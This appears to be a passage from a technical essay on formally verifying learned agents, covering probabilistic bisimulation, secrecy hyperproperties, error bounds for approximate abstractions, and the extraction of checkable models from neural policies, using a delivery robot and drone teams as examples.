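For a Markov chain, it isn't enough that two states can reach the same blocks. They must reach them equally often. Katoen (2011), in *Probabilistic Bisimulation*, gives the definition that Larsen and Skou introduced. Related states s and t have the same labels, and for every block C,

P(s, C) = P(t, C)

where P(s, C) is the total probability of stepping from s to any state in C.

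The totals can agree even when the individual probabilities don't. In the earlier example, a loaded robot in the corridor reaches an empty junction with an invented probability of 0.998. Suppose also that a camera already on stays on with probability 0.9, and one that is off comes on with probability 0.3, independently of everything else.

| Loaded, in the corridor | To empty junction, camera on | To empty junction, camera off | Total |
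|---|---|---|---|
| Camera on | 0.8982 | 0.0998 | 0.998 |
| Camera off | 0.2994 | 0.6986 | 0.998 |

The same check works for the junction with a person, where both totals are 0.002, and for every other step, so dropping the camera is a probabilistic bisimulation.

The model checker's equations for the chance x(s) of ever being close to a person show why the answer survives. If x has a single value x(C) on each block, the terms on the right-hand side group together:

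Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′) = Σ P(s, C) · x(C)

The first sum runs over states and the second over blocks. Bisimilar states have the same P(s, C), so they have the same equation, and the 24 equations reduce to 12. Assigning each block's solution to both of its states solves the original system.

A similar argument covers PCTL\*, the probabilistic counterpart of CTL\*, in which a formula can bound the probability of any LTL pattern and can nest such bounds. The probability that a run passes through a given sequence of blocks is a product of block probabilities, and is the same from every state in the starting block. Dehnert and colleagues credit Aziz and colleagues with the theorem that bisimilar states satisfy the same PCTL\* formulas, including those with time limits. Conversely, states that satisfy the same PCTL\* formulas are bisimilar. Katoen's lecture gives a small logic that is enough for this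 converse, with only labels, "and", and upper bounds on the probability that the next state satisfies a formula.

Larsen and Skou's *Bisimulation through probabilistic testing* (1992) shows that testing can tell apart processes that are not bisimilar. Panangaden notes in *Probabilistic Bisimulation* (2016) that their theorem assumed discrete systems with bounded branching. Researchers later extended such results to continuous state spaces, which matters for a robot whose sensor noise can take any value in a range.

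Probabilistic bisimulation can also reveal regularities that nobody planned for. In the dice game craps, a player whose first roll is 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 or 10 keeps rolling, and wins if that number comes up again before a 7 or loses if a 7 comes up first. The game has nine states, one for each of these six numbers plus the start, a win and a loss. With two dice, 4 and 10 are equally likely, as are 5 and 9, and 6 and 8, so the states in each pair merge, which leaves six states.

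On a wireless communication protocol, Katoen reports reductions from 1,125 states to 71 in the smallest case and from 3,101,445 to 135,752 in the largest. Total verification time fell by a factor of 6 to 11. These gains are considerable for a method that preserves every PCTL\* formula, though the largest quotient is still large. The usual algorithms also need the full state space before they can reduce it, which Dehnert and colleagues call their main drawback.

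A learned policy's probabilities are not as neat as the exact ones a protocol designer writes into a model. If the network picks the action with the highest score, small differences in the scores often don't change its choice. The camera light might shift the scores slightly but leave the chosen action the same in every situation, and then the bisimulation holds. If the network draws its action at random according to the scores, the chance of meeting a person might be 0.0020 with the light off and 0.0021 with it on. The two states are then no longer bisimilar, so the exact theorem doesn't apply, even though the bisimulation distance between them would be small.

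### Secrets that leak when choices disappear

All the formulas so far describe one run at a time, or the branches from one state. Secrecy compares separate runs, because whether an observer can infer a secret depends on which other runs could have produced the same observations. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the name for such statements. An ordinary property is the set of runs that satisfy it, and a hyperproperty is a set of such sets, so it is true or false of the system's whole set of runs.

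Suppose that the delivery robot sometimes carries valuables, and that a thief can see whether it turns left or right at the junction. The engineer's model leaves the turn open, so it has four kinds of run:

- valuables, left
- valuables, right
- ordinary parcel, left
- ordinary parcel, right

The requirement is that every run has a counterpart with the same turn and the other kind of load. The model meets it because it allows either turn with either load. Training then produces a policy that always goes left with valuables and right with ordinary parcels, so only two of the four kinds of run remain. The model can still match every step of the trained robot, so every universal CTL\* formula that is true of the model is true of the robot. But the robot violates the requirement, because a thief who sees it turn left can tell that it is carrying valuables.

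The leak appeared and the stop button failed for the same reason, which is that the model allows runs the robot cannot perform. Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* explains that removing runs preserves properties of single runs, but a hyperproperty that is true of a set of runs need not be true of its subsets. *A probabilistic approach to information hiding* calls this the "refinement paradox". *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) gives a more recent example, in which an implementation of message passing leaks the receiver's status to the sender, although the abstraction it was built from keeps that status secret.

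Leaving a learned agent's choices open is a natural way to model it before training has finished, or to cover several retrained versions. Such a model is safe to use for checking "never close to a person", because its runs include every policy's runs. It is not safe for checking secrecy, because a policy removes some of the choices, and the remaining runs may reveal the secret.

Some hyperproperties do survive. According to *Witnessing Secure Compilation* (2019), ordinary refinement is enough when the statement is universal, meaning it must hold for every combination of runs. "Any two runs make the same turn" is universal, so if it held for all pairs of runs in the model, it would hold for all pairs in any subset of those runs. The four-run model fails it, so the engineer gets a warning rather than a false assurance. The original requirement alternates between "for every run" and "there is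 a run", and for such statements the paper adds a bisimulation to the refinement.

Bisimulation is enough because, as Katoen notes, bisimilar systems have the same set of traces, and a hyperproperty about traces depends only on that set. But the labels must include what the thief observes. If a model labels only deliveries and close encounters, its traces leave out the turns.

Some one-way relations are also strong enough to preserve hyperproperties. For programs that share data, *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) defines a stricter form of refinement that does so and proves it equivalent to forward simulation, which matches each step of the implementation with a sequence of abstract steps. In effect, the requirement has to hold however the program's choices are resolved, so the model of the robot would have failed it on the policy that turns left only with valuables. That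 equivalence covered finite runs. In *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation*, Derrick, Doherty and colleagues (2021) show that for infinite runs, forward simulation no longer preserves liveness hyperproperties, which require that something eventually happens. They restore the result by adding a condition that forces progress.

A requirement about which runs are possible can be true even if the frequencies of those runs leak information. If the robot turns left on 90% of trips with valuables and on 10% of other trips, all four kinds of run exist, so the requirement is true. But if half of all trips carry valuables, a thief who follows every left turn will be right nine times out of ten. An engineer who wants to rule this out needs a requirement about probabilities and a model that preserves them.

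### Which relation for which question

| Relation between system and model | What survives | Direction | Typical safety question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation (the model can match every step of the system) | LTL, universal CTL\*, universal hyperproperties | From model to system only; a failure may be a false alarm | Is the robot never close to a person? |
| Bisimulation | All of CTL\*, and hyperproperties about traces of the chosen labels | Both ways | Can the robot always be stopped? |
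| Stuttering equivalence, with endless stays treated separately | CTL\* without ◯, so no deadlines | Both ways | Does the robot eventually deliver? |
| Probabilistic bisimulation | All of PCTL\*, including time limits | Both ways | Is the chance of a close encounter within 20 steps at most 0.01? |

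## Properties that survive an approximate abstraction

Probabilistic bisimulation requires probabilities to be exactly equal, and those in a model learned from data almost never are. If the delivery robot drives to the junction 5,000 times and meets a person on 11 trips, the natural estimate of the chance of meeting someone is 0.0022. The true value might be 0.0020 or 0.0021, and no finite number of trips can determine it exactly.

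Merging states adds another error, as Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) point out in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*. Suppose a robot always moves forward 20 centimetres per step, and a model divides its route into one-metre cells. The robot leaves each cell after exactly five steps, but the model records only which cell the robot is in, so it gives an 80% chance of staying and a 20% chance of moving on at every step.

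### A distance instead of a yes or no

In *Metrics for Labeled Markov Systems* (1999), Desharnais, Gupta and colleagues objected that existing notions of equivalence were too sensitive to exact probabilities. They replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance, and their 2004 version covers continuous processes. The bisimulation distance d(s, t) is 0 exactly when s and t are bisimilar, and at most 1. In the form that compares labels, d(s, t) = 1 if the labels of s and t differ, and otherwise

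d(s, t) = γ · W(P(s), P(t))

Here P(s) is the distribution over next states from s, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later differences count for less. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total of m · d(u, v) over all ways of turning one distribution into the other, where each move shifts an amount m of probability from state u to state v. The definition has d on both sides, but only one function satisfies it.

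Consider again a robot whose chance of meeting a person is 0.0020 with the camera light off and 0.0021 with it on. Suppose this is the chance at every step, the light never changes, and the run ends at the first encounter. The cheapest way to match the two distributions moves 0.0001 of probability between "close" and "not close", at a cost of 1 per unit. Another 0.9979 stays in the two driving states, whose distance is the unknown d:

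d = γ · (0.0001 · 1 + 0.9979 · d)

With γ = 0.99, d is about 0.0082. That is 82 times the one-step difference, because the difference recurs at every step.

The distance also equals the largest gap between s and t in the value of any formula in a suitable discounted logic. One such formula gives the discounted probability of reaching a label, where an event at step k is weighted by γᵏ. Suppose the robot's shift ends with probability 1 − γ before each step. The discounted probability is then the chance that the event happens before the shift ends, and with γ = 0.99 the robot completes 99 steps on average. For the label "close", this probability is about 0.165 with the light off and 0.172 with it on. The gap of 0.007 is within the distance of 0.0082, as it must be.

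### A bound from one-step errors

Computing this distance directly is impractical for a large or unknown system. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez bound it using the transition loss L_P, which compares only single steps. For each real state s, take the real distribution over next abstract states and the one that the model predicts from h(s), the abstract state of s. Their total variation is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of abstract states. If the real chances are 0.998 and 0.002 and the model predicts 0.990 and 0.010, the total variation is 0.008. L_P is the average of this number over the states the policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them:

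L_P = E[TV(real next step from s, modelled next step from h(s))]

(The full definition also averages over actions.)

To see how L_P limits the error in a discounted reachability probability, write x(s) for the real value at s, y(h(s)) for the model's value, and e for the average of |x(s) − y(h(s))|. If s already has the target label, so does h(s). Both values are then 1 and there is no error. Otherwise, each value is γ times the average value one step later, and the two averages can differ for two reasons:

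- The model may be wrong about the value of the state that the robot really reaches next. Over the long run, the next state is distributed just like the current one, so the average error there is e again.
- The model may predict the wrong distribution over next states. All its values lie between 0 and 1, so this changes the average value by at most the total variation, which is L_P on average.

Together these give e ≤ γ(e + L_P), and solving for e gives

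e ≤ γ L_P / (1 − γ)

The bound is the average error per step, L_P, times the average number of steps in a shift, γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and L_P = 0.0001, the average error is at most 0.0099.

The definition of L_P does not refer to the target. Delgrange and colleagues prove the same bound for the average bisimulation distance between a state and its abstract state, so one measurement covers every discounted property in the logic. They note in a later paper that such logics can express discounted versions of safety and of much more general temporal specifications. An engineer can therefore measure L_P before anyone has chosen which property to check, as the property-agnostic order requires.

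However, the bound can be very loose. In the example with one-metre cells, the model is off by 0.2 at four of the five positions in each cell and by 0.8 at the last, so L_P = 0.32. With γ = 0.99 the bound is about 32, which is useless for a probability. But the model's discounted probability that the robot reaches the next cell is 0.952, while the real values range from 0.951 to 0.990, and the average error over the five positions is only about 0.02. So although a small L_P guarantees a good model, a model with a large L_P may still be accurate for a given question.

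### What the bound assumes

The proof requires the system to be ergodic, meaning that under any policy, how often it visits each state in the long run does not depend on where it starts. Training in episodes satisfies this, because each episode returns the agent to the start. Without ergodicity, the bound covers only sets of states that the system never leaves once it enters them. For example, if a robot is certain to fall down the stairs eventually and stay there, its long-run average reflects only the time it spends at the bottom, so a model could have L_P = 0 without including the stairs.

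The abstraction must also preserve labels. Delgrange and colleagues ensure this by reserving a bit of the abstract state for each label chosen before training.

Finally, the average is over the states visited by the policy being checked. In their method, this is the distilled policy, which chooses actions from the abstract state, and not the original network.

L_P is hard to measure, so Delgrange and colleagues estimate an upper bound on it. They run the policy, record the probability the model gave to each step that occurred, and average one minus that probability. Estimating this within ε with confidence 1 − δ takes ln(4/δ)/(2ε²) steps, however many states the system has. For ε = 0.01 and 99.5% confidence, that is about 33,400 steps. The estimate rises with randomness as well as error, so even a perfect model of a fair coin scores 1/2. This may partly explain why the values in their experiments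 were mostly between 1/5 and 3/5. Even at 1/5, the bound on the average error is below 1 only if γ is below 5/6, which corresponds to shifts of fewer than five steps.

### How errors grow over time

Many safety questions concern what happens before a deadline, with no discounting of later steps. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, call two states ε-bisimilar if they have the same labels and, for any move from one, the other has a move that matches all but at most ε of the probability and leads to states that are again ε-bisimilar. Here ε is a worst case over all related states, whereas L_P is an average.

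Now run the system and the model side by side and coordinate their random choices as closely as possible. At each step they stay matched with probability at least 1 − ε, so they stay matched for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ. While they are matched, they produce the same labels. For any property that k steps settle, the two probabilities therefore differ by at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

With ε = 0.01, a mismatch of 1% per step, this gives:

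| Steps | Largest possible difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

Bian and Abate prove that no smaller bound works in general. In their example, one system never reaches the target, and the other has a chance ε of reaching it at each step. With ε = 0.01, the second system reaches the target within 100 steps with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, compared with 0 for the first.

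The bound works well over short horizons. Bian and Abate tested it on a made-up weather process, dividing its continuous humidity variable into 1,000 cells. The finite model gave a probability of 0.365437 for two consecutive rainy days within the next three. The exact probability is 0.365845, so the error was about 0.0004, well within their bound of 0.003.

Their definition is strict because small differences between neighbouring states can add up to a large one. Consider a row of 101 states in which the first has no chance of reaching the target in its next step, the second has a 1% chance, and so on up to 100%. Each state differs from its neighbour by only 1%. Under a weaker definition in the literature, an approximate bisimulation can therefore relate a state that leads to the first state in the row to one that leads to the last. After two steps, the one that leads to the last state is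 certain to have reached the target, and the other cannot have reached it. An engineer who merges states must therefore compare all the states in a group, not just neighbours.

### "Never" and "infinitely often"

Properties without a deadline or discount can fail however small the mismatch is. For example, the real robot might have a one-in-a-million chance per step of getting close to a person, while the model leaves this transition out.

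| Probability of a close encounter | Model | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Within 100 steps | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Within 10,000 steps | 0 | 0.01 |
| Within 1,000,000 steps | 0 | 0.63 |
| Ever | 0 | 1 |

The model is accurate for the first two questions but completely wrong for the last, because □¬close has probability 1 in the model and 0 in reality.

"Infinitely often" is equally fragile. □◇delivered means that the robot keeps making deliveries forever. If its motor has a one-in-a-million chance per step of failing permanently, this property also has probability 0, but a model that omits the failure assigns it probability 1. Conversely, a model that includes a one-in-a-million chance per step of a permanent breakdown that cannot happen wrongly predicts that the deliveries will eventually stop.

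In a finite Markov chain, whether an LTL formula holds with probability 1 depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. L_P, however, counts a missing transition only in proportion to its probability.

### What sampling can guarantee

More data can't solve this problem because it can't reveal every possible transition. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) show why in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. They study agents that try to learn a policy that maximizes the probability of satisfying an LTL formula. They call a formula learnable if some algorithm finds, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy within ε of the best, using a number of samples that doesn't depend on the environment's unknown probabilities.

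Their example has a start state, a goal and a trap. One action leads to the goal with probability p and otherwise stays put. The other leads to the trap with probability p and otherwise stays put. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. Until the agent has seen at least one of these rare transitions, it can only guess which environment it is in. For success with probability 1 − δ in both, it needs at least

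N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

samples. With δ = 0.1, that is 1,609 samples for p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million for p = 0.000001. The agent doesn't know p, so no fixed number is enough.

Yang and colleagues extend this argument to every LTL formula that is not finitary. A formula is finitary if there is some horizon H such that the first H steps always decide whether it is true. Their theorem says that an LTL formula is learnable if and only if it is finitary, so "stay safe for 100 steps" is learnable, but "always stay safe" and "eventually deliver" are not. They also ran several existing algorithms on the example with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the number of samples needed for reliable learning rose steeply as p fell.

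The theorem is about finding a good policy, but checking an existing one is difficult for much the same reason. A verifier who has not seen a transition in N samples cannot tell whether it is impossible or just much rarer than one in N. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) quotes a remark by Daca and colleagues that checking LTL statistically on a Markov chain requires some prior information about the chain. It also lists two kinds of information that have restored guarantees: which transitions are possible, and the smallest probability of any possible transition.

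Sampling is straightforward when a minimum transition probability is known. If every possible transition from a state has probability at least 0.001, then 4,603 samples from that state leave at most a 1% chance of missing any particular one. A programmer who writes a communication protocol may know such a minimum, but it is hard to see how anyone would find one for a building full of people.

Another option is to choose a different property. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), Yang, Littman and Carbin prove that an objective is learnable if it is uniformly continuous, meaning that for every ε there is a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have values within ε of each other. Discounted reachability meets this condition because an event after step H counts for at most γᴴ. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, a horizon of 459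 steps is enough. The property that an event never happens does not meet it, since two runs can agree for a million steps and still have opposite values. The condition is sufficient for learnability but not necessary.

Discounting changes what the property means, though. When γ = 0.99, a collision in step 1,000 has a weight of only 0.00004. For a robot that works all year, "unlikely to hit anyone during the next few hundred steps" is a much weaker guarantee than "never hits anyone". A finite deadline as long as the robot's working life would be closer to what people want, but the error bound grows with the deadline. I expect most useful guarantees to cover a single trip or shift, with the risk added up over many trips.

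### Rare states

An average over visited states is least informative about the states visited least often. Suppose a person is nearby in 0.2% of the robot's steps, and the model is completely wrong in those states but perfect in all others. L_P is then 0.002, which looks excellent.

Delgrange and colleagues also give a bound for individual states. Write ξ(s) for the share of time that the policy spends in s. The error at s contributes ξ(s) times its size to the average, and no contribution is negative, so

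error at s ≤ (1/ξ(s)) · γ L_P / (1 − γ)

For the group of all states with a person nearby, the factor 1/ξ is 500. With L_P = 0.002 and γ = 0.99, the bound on the group's average error is 99, so it allows any error. In a continuous space, the agent usually spends no share of its time in any single exact state, so the bound can be useful only for groups of states.

This factor matters even for the risk from the start of a trip, which is what engineers usually want to know. If a trip takes 50 steps, the robot spends about 1/50 of its time in the start state, so the bound there is 50 times the average bound. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 with γ = 0.99 requires L_P to be at most 0.01/(50 × 99), or about 0.000002. Estimating a loss to that accuracy with 99.5% confidence takes more than 800 billion steps by the earlier formula.

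If people are seldom nearby, errors about them add little to the robot's average risk, so the average is right to give them little weight. But a safety limit is often small compared with the bound, and a person who steps into the robot's path cares about what it does then. Engineers could stage many encounters and measure the one-step error in those states separately, but they would have to suspect in advance that encounters matter, and building the abstraction first was partly meant to avoid that.

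### When the policy or the surroundings change

L_P also depends on the policy, because the policy determines which states the average includes, so a guarantee can quickly lapse when the policy changes. Suppose the warehouse robot that discovers a shortcut spends 0.1% of its training steps there, and on a tenth of those steps a forklift does something the model doesn't predict. If the model is perfect elsewhere, L_P is 0.0001, and the average error is at most about 0.01 with γ = 0.99. Once the robot prefers the shortcut and spends half its time there, L_P is 0.05 and the bound is almost 5, even though the forklifts behave as they did before.

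The surroundings can change too. If the warehouse reroutes its forklifts down the main corridor, the real probabilities change while the policy and the model stay the same, so the old value of L_P no longer applies.

Delgrange's 2026 paper on foundation world models argues that current estimates of abstraction error are conservative and often static because they assume fixed data or a fully explored state space. It proposes certificates that are updated as the agent collects data. The agent would estimate the model's error in each region and pass these estimates to the verifier. The verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified until there was enough data about it, and the estimates would limit how far ahead the agent could plan with the model. If the safety margin shrank, the verifier could reject a policy update or direct the agent to collect data where the model was weak.

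The paper includes these certificates in its research agenda but contains no algorithm or experiment for them. Delgrange cites safe policy improvement as a possible starting point. In this approach, an agent keeps every model consistent with its data and accepts a new policy only if it is no worse than the old one in all of those models. This works for small systems with fixed datasets, but it needs a lot of data. Theorems now exist for deep reinforcement learning too, but Delgrange says they have not yet led to practical algorithms that use the world model to choose actions.

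Marking a region as uncertified seems the most useful part of the proposal, because it doesn't depend on a particular safety property and it warns engineers where the model's answers are unreliable. Removing the mark is harder, because somebody has to collect data in the shortcut while it may still be dangerous, perhaps by driving the robot slowly under supervision. To show with 95% confidence that forklifts appear on fewer than one pass in a thousand, the robot needs 2,995 independent passes without meeting one. At 50 passes a day that takes 60 days, so if the warehouse reroutes its forklifts every month, the certificate is never up to date.

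## Obtaining a checkable model from a learned agent

All the guarantees so far assume that an abstraction already exists. An engineer who already knew the delivery robot's rules wrote its 12-state model, but a trained network has no written rules. The engineer has to build a model from the network's weights, its responses to chosen inputs, or recordings of the agent's behavior.

### Policy, environment, or both together

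Such a model can describe the policy, the environment, or the two running together.

| Object | What the model gives | A question it can answer about the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | An action for each situation | Does the robot ever choose "drive" when a person is straight ahead? |
| Environment | Probabilities of next states for each state and action | How likely is it that someone is at the junction when the robot arrives? |
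| Both together | Probabilities of next states for each state | How likely is a close encounter on one trip? |

Most safety questions need both together, and an engineer can combine separate models of the two or learn a single model from recorded runs. The term "world model" is ambiguous about which of these models someone means. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people use it for predictive models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions jointly.

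The policy in the model may differ from the one in the robot. Some methods analyse the original network, while others train a simpler policy to imitate it, called a distilled policy, and verify that instead. A proof about the distilled policy covers the robot if the engineer installs that policy in it. If the original network stays in the robot, the engineer also has to bound the difference between the two policies.

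### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network's memory is an internal vector that it carries from one input to the next. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) turns such networks into finite automata, which have a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them on each input. It uses L\*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987, which treats the system as a black box and relies on two kinds of query. A membership query runs the system on one input sequence and records whether the system accepts it. An equivalence query compares a proposed automaton with the system and returns a sequence on which they disagree, if there is one.

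Suppose a recurrent network reads the outcomes of the robot's deliveries, written s for success and f for failure, and accepts a sequence when the robot should call for help. In training it has learned to accept whenever the last two deliveries failed. L\* recovers this rule as follows:

1. It tries the empty sequence, s and f. The network rejects all three, so the first proposal is an automaton with a single state that rejects everything.
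2. An equivalence query returns the counterexample ff, which the network accepts.
3. The sequence f now needs a state of its own, because adding another f leads to acceptance after f but not after the empty sequence. The sequence ff needs a third state, because the network accepts it.
4. More membership queries fill in the steps between the three states, and the next equivalence query finds no disagreement.

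Two sequences share a state when each continuation gives the same yes-or-no answer after both. Causal states are defined the same way, with the probability of each continuation in place of the yes-or-no answer.

Running the network answers a membership query, but equivalence queries are hard because there are infinitely many sequences to compare. Weiss and colleagues approximate equivalence queries with a second automaton, which they build by dividing the network's internal vectors into regions, starting with a single region that contains every vector. They run this automaton and the one L\* proposes on the same inputs, and when the two conflict, they run the network to see which is wrong. If the proposed automaton is wrong, L\* receives a counterexample. If the regions are too coarse, they split one and restart the comparison.

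The process ends when the two automata agree or time runs out. Weiss and colleagues point out that agreement does not guarantee that either one matches the network, and that for some networks the automaton can exceed 30,000 states. But every state they extract corresponds to inputs that the network treats differently. The extraction also produced sequences that some networks misclassified, even though those networks had perfect scores on their training and test data for simple languages.

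Splitting one region at a time improved on earlier work, which divided every dimension of the internal vector into equal intervals. With two intervals per dimension, a network with 8 internal values has 2⁸ = 256 regions, but one with 128 values has about 3 × 10³⁸. Marzari and Marchesini (2026) report in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that methods for extracting automata from recurrent policies still scale exponentially with the size of the internal vector, which limits them to small networks. Their method samples internal vectors that the agent could plausibly reach and estimates how many of them lead to a given unwanted action, without building an automaton.

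L\* also needs at least one query for every combination of state and input symbol. That is trivial with three states and two symbols, but for an agent that reads text from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (word fragments), an automaton with just 100 states would need at least 10 million queries. An engineer could reduce this number by first sorting the text into a few kinds of event, such as "the user refused permission", but would have to decide in advance which events matter.

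An extracted automaton describes only the policy. To find the chance of a close encounter, the engineer still has to combine the automaton with a model of the building and the people in it.

### Decision trees in place of networks

A decision tree reaches an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "is the nearest target within two cells?" A model checker can handle those tests far more easily than a network's arithmetic. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) distilled the learned policies of simulated drone teams into decision trees. The drones exchange messages while looking for three targets on a 20 × 20 grid.

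Farooq and Iqbal recorded 100,000 decisions by the trained networks and fitted a decision tree for each drone. With five drones, the trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of 20,000 new situations. Much of that agreement came from features they designed by hand, such as distances to targets and the number of drones in range. Trees that used only the raw observations agreed with the networks 78.2% of the time.

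Farooq and Iqbal then put the trees into a PRISM model, where the rules of the grid were already known. A joint model of five drones would have been too large, so they checked each pair separately and added up the collision probabilities. The sum is a valid upper bound on the probability of any collision if each pair's probability is correct. However, a drone's behaviour also depends on drones outside the pair, and the model represents those with statistics from 1,000 recorded runs. Of 18 properties, 16 met their thresholds, including all five safety properties. The two that failed were about capturing all the targets in time and dividing up roles.

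These results are about the trees, but the aim was to show that the networks are safe. If a tree disagrees with its network on a share ε of decisions, then over H steps the probability of something bad can differ by at most H · ε. With ε = 0.021, H = 200 and a verified collision probability of 0.003, the bound for the networks is

0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2

Farooq and Iqbal themselves call this bound of 4.2 vacuous, since no probability exceeds 1. For the bound to guarantee the 1% threshold for collisions, ε would have to be at most 0.000035, so the tree would have to match the network on at least 99.9965% of decisions. At 97.9% agreement, if disagreements were independent, a single drone's tree would match its network throughout only about 1.4% of full-length episodes.

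They therefore ran the original networks for 10,000 simulated episodes and compared the results with the tree model on six of the 18 properties.

| Property | Tree model | Original networks | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones collide | 0.3% | 0.2% | ±0.09 |
| A drone violates the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% | ±0.26 |
| Drones keep a minimum distance | 97.2% | 97.8% | ±0.29 |
| They capture at least one target | 97.8% | 98.4% | ±0.25 |
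| They capture all three targets | 43.8% | 48.2% | ±0.98 |
| They coordinate a capture | 82.4% | 86.1% | ±0.68 |

All six differences exceed their 95% margins, so chance alone is unlikely to explain them. This contradicts Farooq and Iqbal's statement that the differences for the safety properties all lie within the margins. Those three differences are still small, and none would change a verdict.

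The tree model looks worse than the networks in every row. One reason may be that each tree takes its predicted action only about 94% of the time on average, which adds random mistakes. When Farooq and Iqbal removed this randomness, the three safety figures moved closer to those of the networks. An error in the cautious direction is welcome, but the error is not guaranteed to be cautious for other properties.

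For the six properties in the table, simulation is enough without the tree model. It puts the networks' collision probability below 0.3%, well under the threshold. The tree model would be most useful for a property that nobody has simulated, but the comparison is only a rough guide to its accuracy there, since the gap ranged from 0.1 to 4.4 points. Farooq and Iqbal found that 68% of the disagreements between trees and networks occurred where a drone had at least three others in range, and only 7% occurred close to a collision. The gap could therefore be larger for a new property about crowded areas than it was for collisions.

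They also consider how errors in the pairwise estimates might add up. For seven drones, they put the worst case at 1.68 percentage points and describe the total as still well below the 1% threshold, but 1.68 points is above it.

Flying the drones with the trees would remove the disagreement between tree and network altogether. The approximate treatment of the other drones would remain.

### Intervals around the original policy

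In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) keep the original network and prove bounds on what it can do. They study policies that choose actions at random, with probabilities the network computes. Each abstract state is a region of concrete states, and the action probabilities vary within that region.

Suppose the robot chooses "drive" with a probability between 0.2 and 0.3, depending on its position in the region. The abstraction records this interval, and the model checker uses whichever value in it makes a failure most likely. An optimisation solver finds the limits by computing the lowest and highest score that the network can give each action anywhere in the region. If an interval is too wide, the method splits the region and repeats the calculation. A similar calculation finds every region that an action can lead to, but it requires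 a known formula for the environment.

The result is an interval MDP, and Bacci and Parker prove that it never understates the risk:

P(failure within k steps, original agent) ≤ worst-case P(failure within k steps, interval MDP)

However, the bound can be far too high. In one benchmark, the agent has to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. With rectangular regions, the upper bound on the probability of failure was 0.63 in one configuration. With octagons and the same settings otherwise, it was 0, so the policy was safe over those 20 steps and the 0.63 came entirely from the shape of the regions. In another benchmark, where one car follows another for 7 steps, the bounds ranged from 0.031 to 0.62 depending on the settings.

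These problems were small, with two to four variables, and the networks had two hidden layers of at most 64 neurons. Bacci and Parker could typically check horizons of no more than 20 steps for the ball, 7 for the car and 6 for an inverted pendulum within three hours.

The only label in their models is "fail", but the rule for splitting regions depends on how much the policy's probabilities vary, not on which states are failures. An engineer could therefore mark different states as failures later and still get a valid upper bound, though perhaps a loose one. The main obstacle for learned agents is modeling the environment. It is easy to write a formula for a bouncing ball, but nobody has one for people walking around a building.

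### Learning the abstraction from recorded behaviour

Delgrange and colleagues learn the environment's behaviour from data, so they don't need such a formula. Their 2023 method, the Wasserstein auto-encoded MDP, whose guarantees depend on fixed labels, produces one model of the policy and environment together. It has four parts.

The encoder turns a concrete state into a short string of bits. In CartPole, where an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, the state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation speed. The encoder turns these four numbers into 9 bits, which gives 2⁹ = 512 abstract states. Some bits copy the labels. A neural network computes the others, each of which is 1 if the corresponding output is positive and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the network in small steps, and a sudden jump from 0 to 1 doesn't show which direction to adjust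 it in, so Delgrange and colleagues train with a smooth curve and replace it with the jump afterwards.

The latent transitions give the probability of each next bit string, given the current one and an action. Their network predicts the bits in order, so that each prediction depends on the earlier bits. Predicting each bit independently can give badly wrong probabilities. Suppose a state leads to "goal" with probability 1/2 and to "unsafe" with probability 1/2, and never to both. A model that treats the two bits as independent gives a probability of 1/4 to a state that is both goal and unsafe, and another 1/4 to a state that is neither.

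The distilled policy chooses an action from the bit string alone. If the real actions are continuous, as with the engines in LunarLander, another network translates a small set of abstract actions into real ones. A decoder is trained to reconstruct the original state from the bits.

All the parts train together to minimise

reconstruction error + L_R + β · (W + L_P)

L_R is the average error in the predicted reward, and L_P is the average one-step error that also appears in the bound. β sets the weight of the terms in brackets. W compares the abstract steps recorded while the original policy runs in the real environment with those the distilled policy produces inside the model.

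W is needed because the training data come from the original policy, but the guarantee is about the distilled one. If the two policies visited very different states, a small error on the training data would be little evidence about the distilled policy. After training, Delgrange and colleagues run the distilled policy in the real environment and estimate L_P again from the states it visits.

The reconstruction error penalizes merging too many states. If every state had the same bit string, the model would predict the next string perfectly and L_P would be 0, but the model would be useless. An earlier version by Delgrange and colleagues was prone to this collapse and needed special handling of the training data to prevent it. The 2023 version showed no collapse and trained up to ten times faster.

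No term in the objective refers to a particular safety property, so the model can be built before the safety specification is known. Apart from the labels, what the bits preserve depends on how the reconstruction error weights different parts of the state. If an indicator light takes up five pixels of a large camera image, losing it barely increases the error.

### What the bound gives on five control tasks

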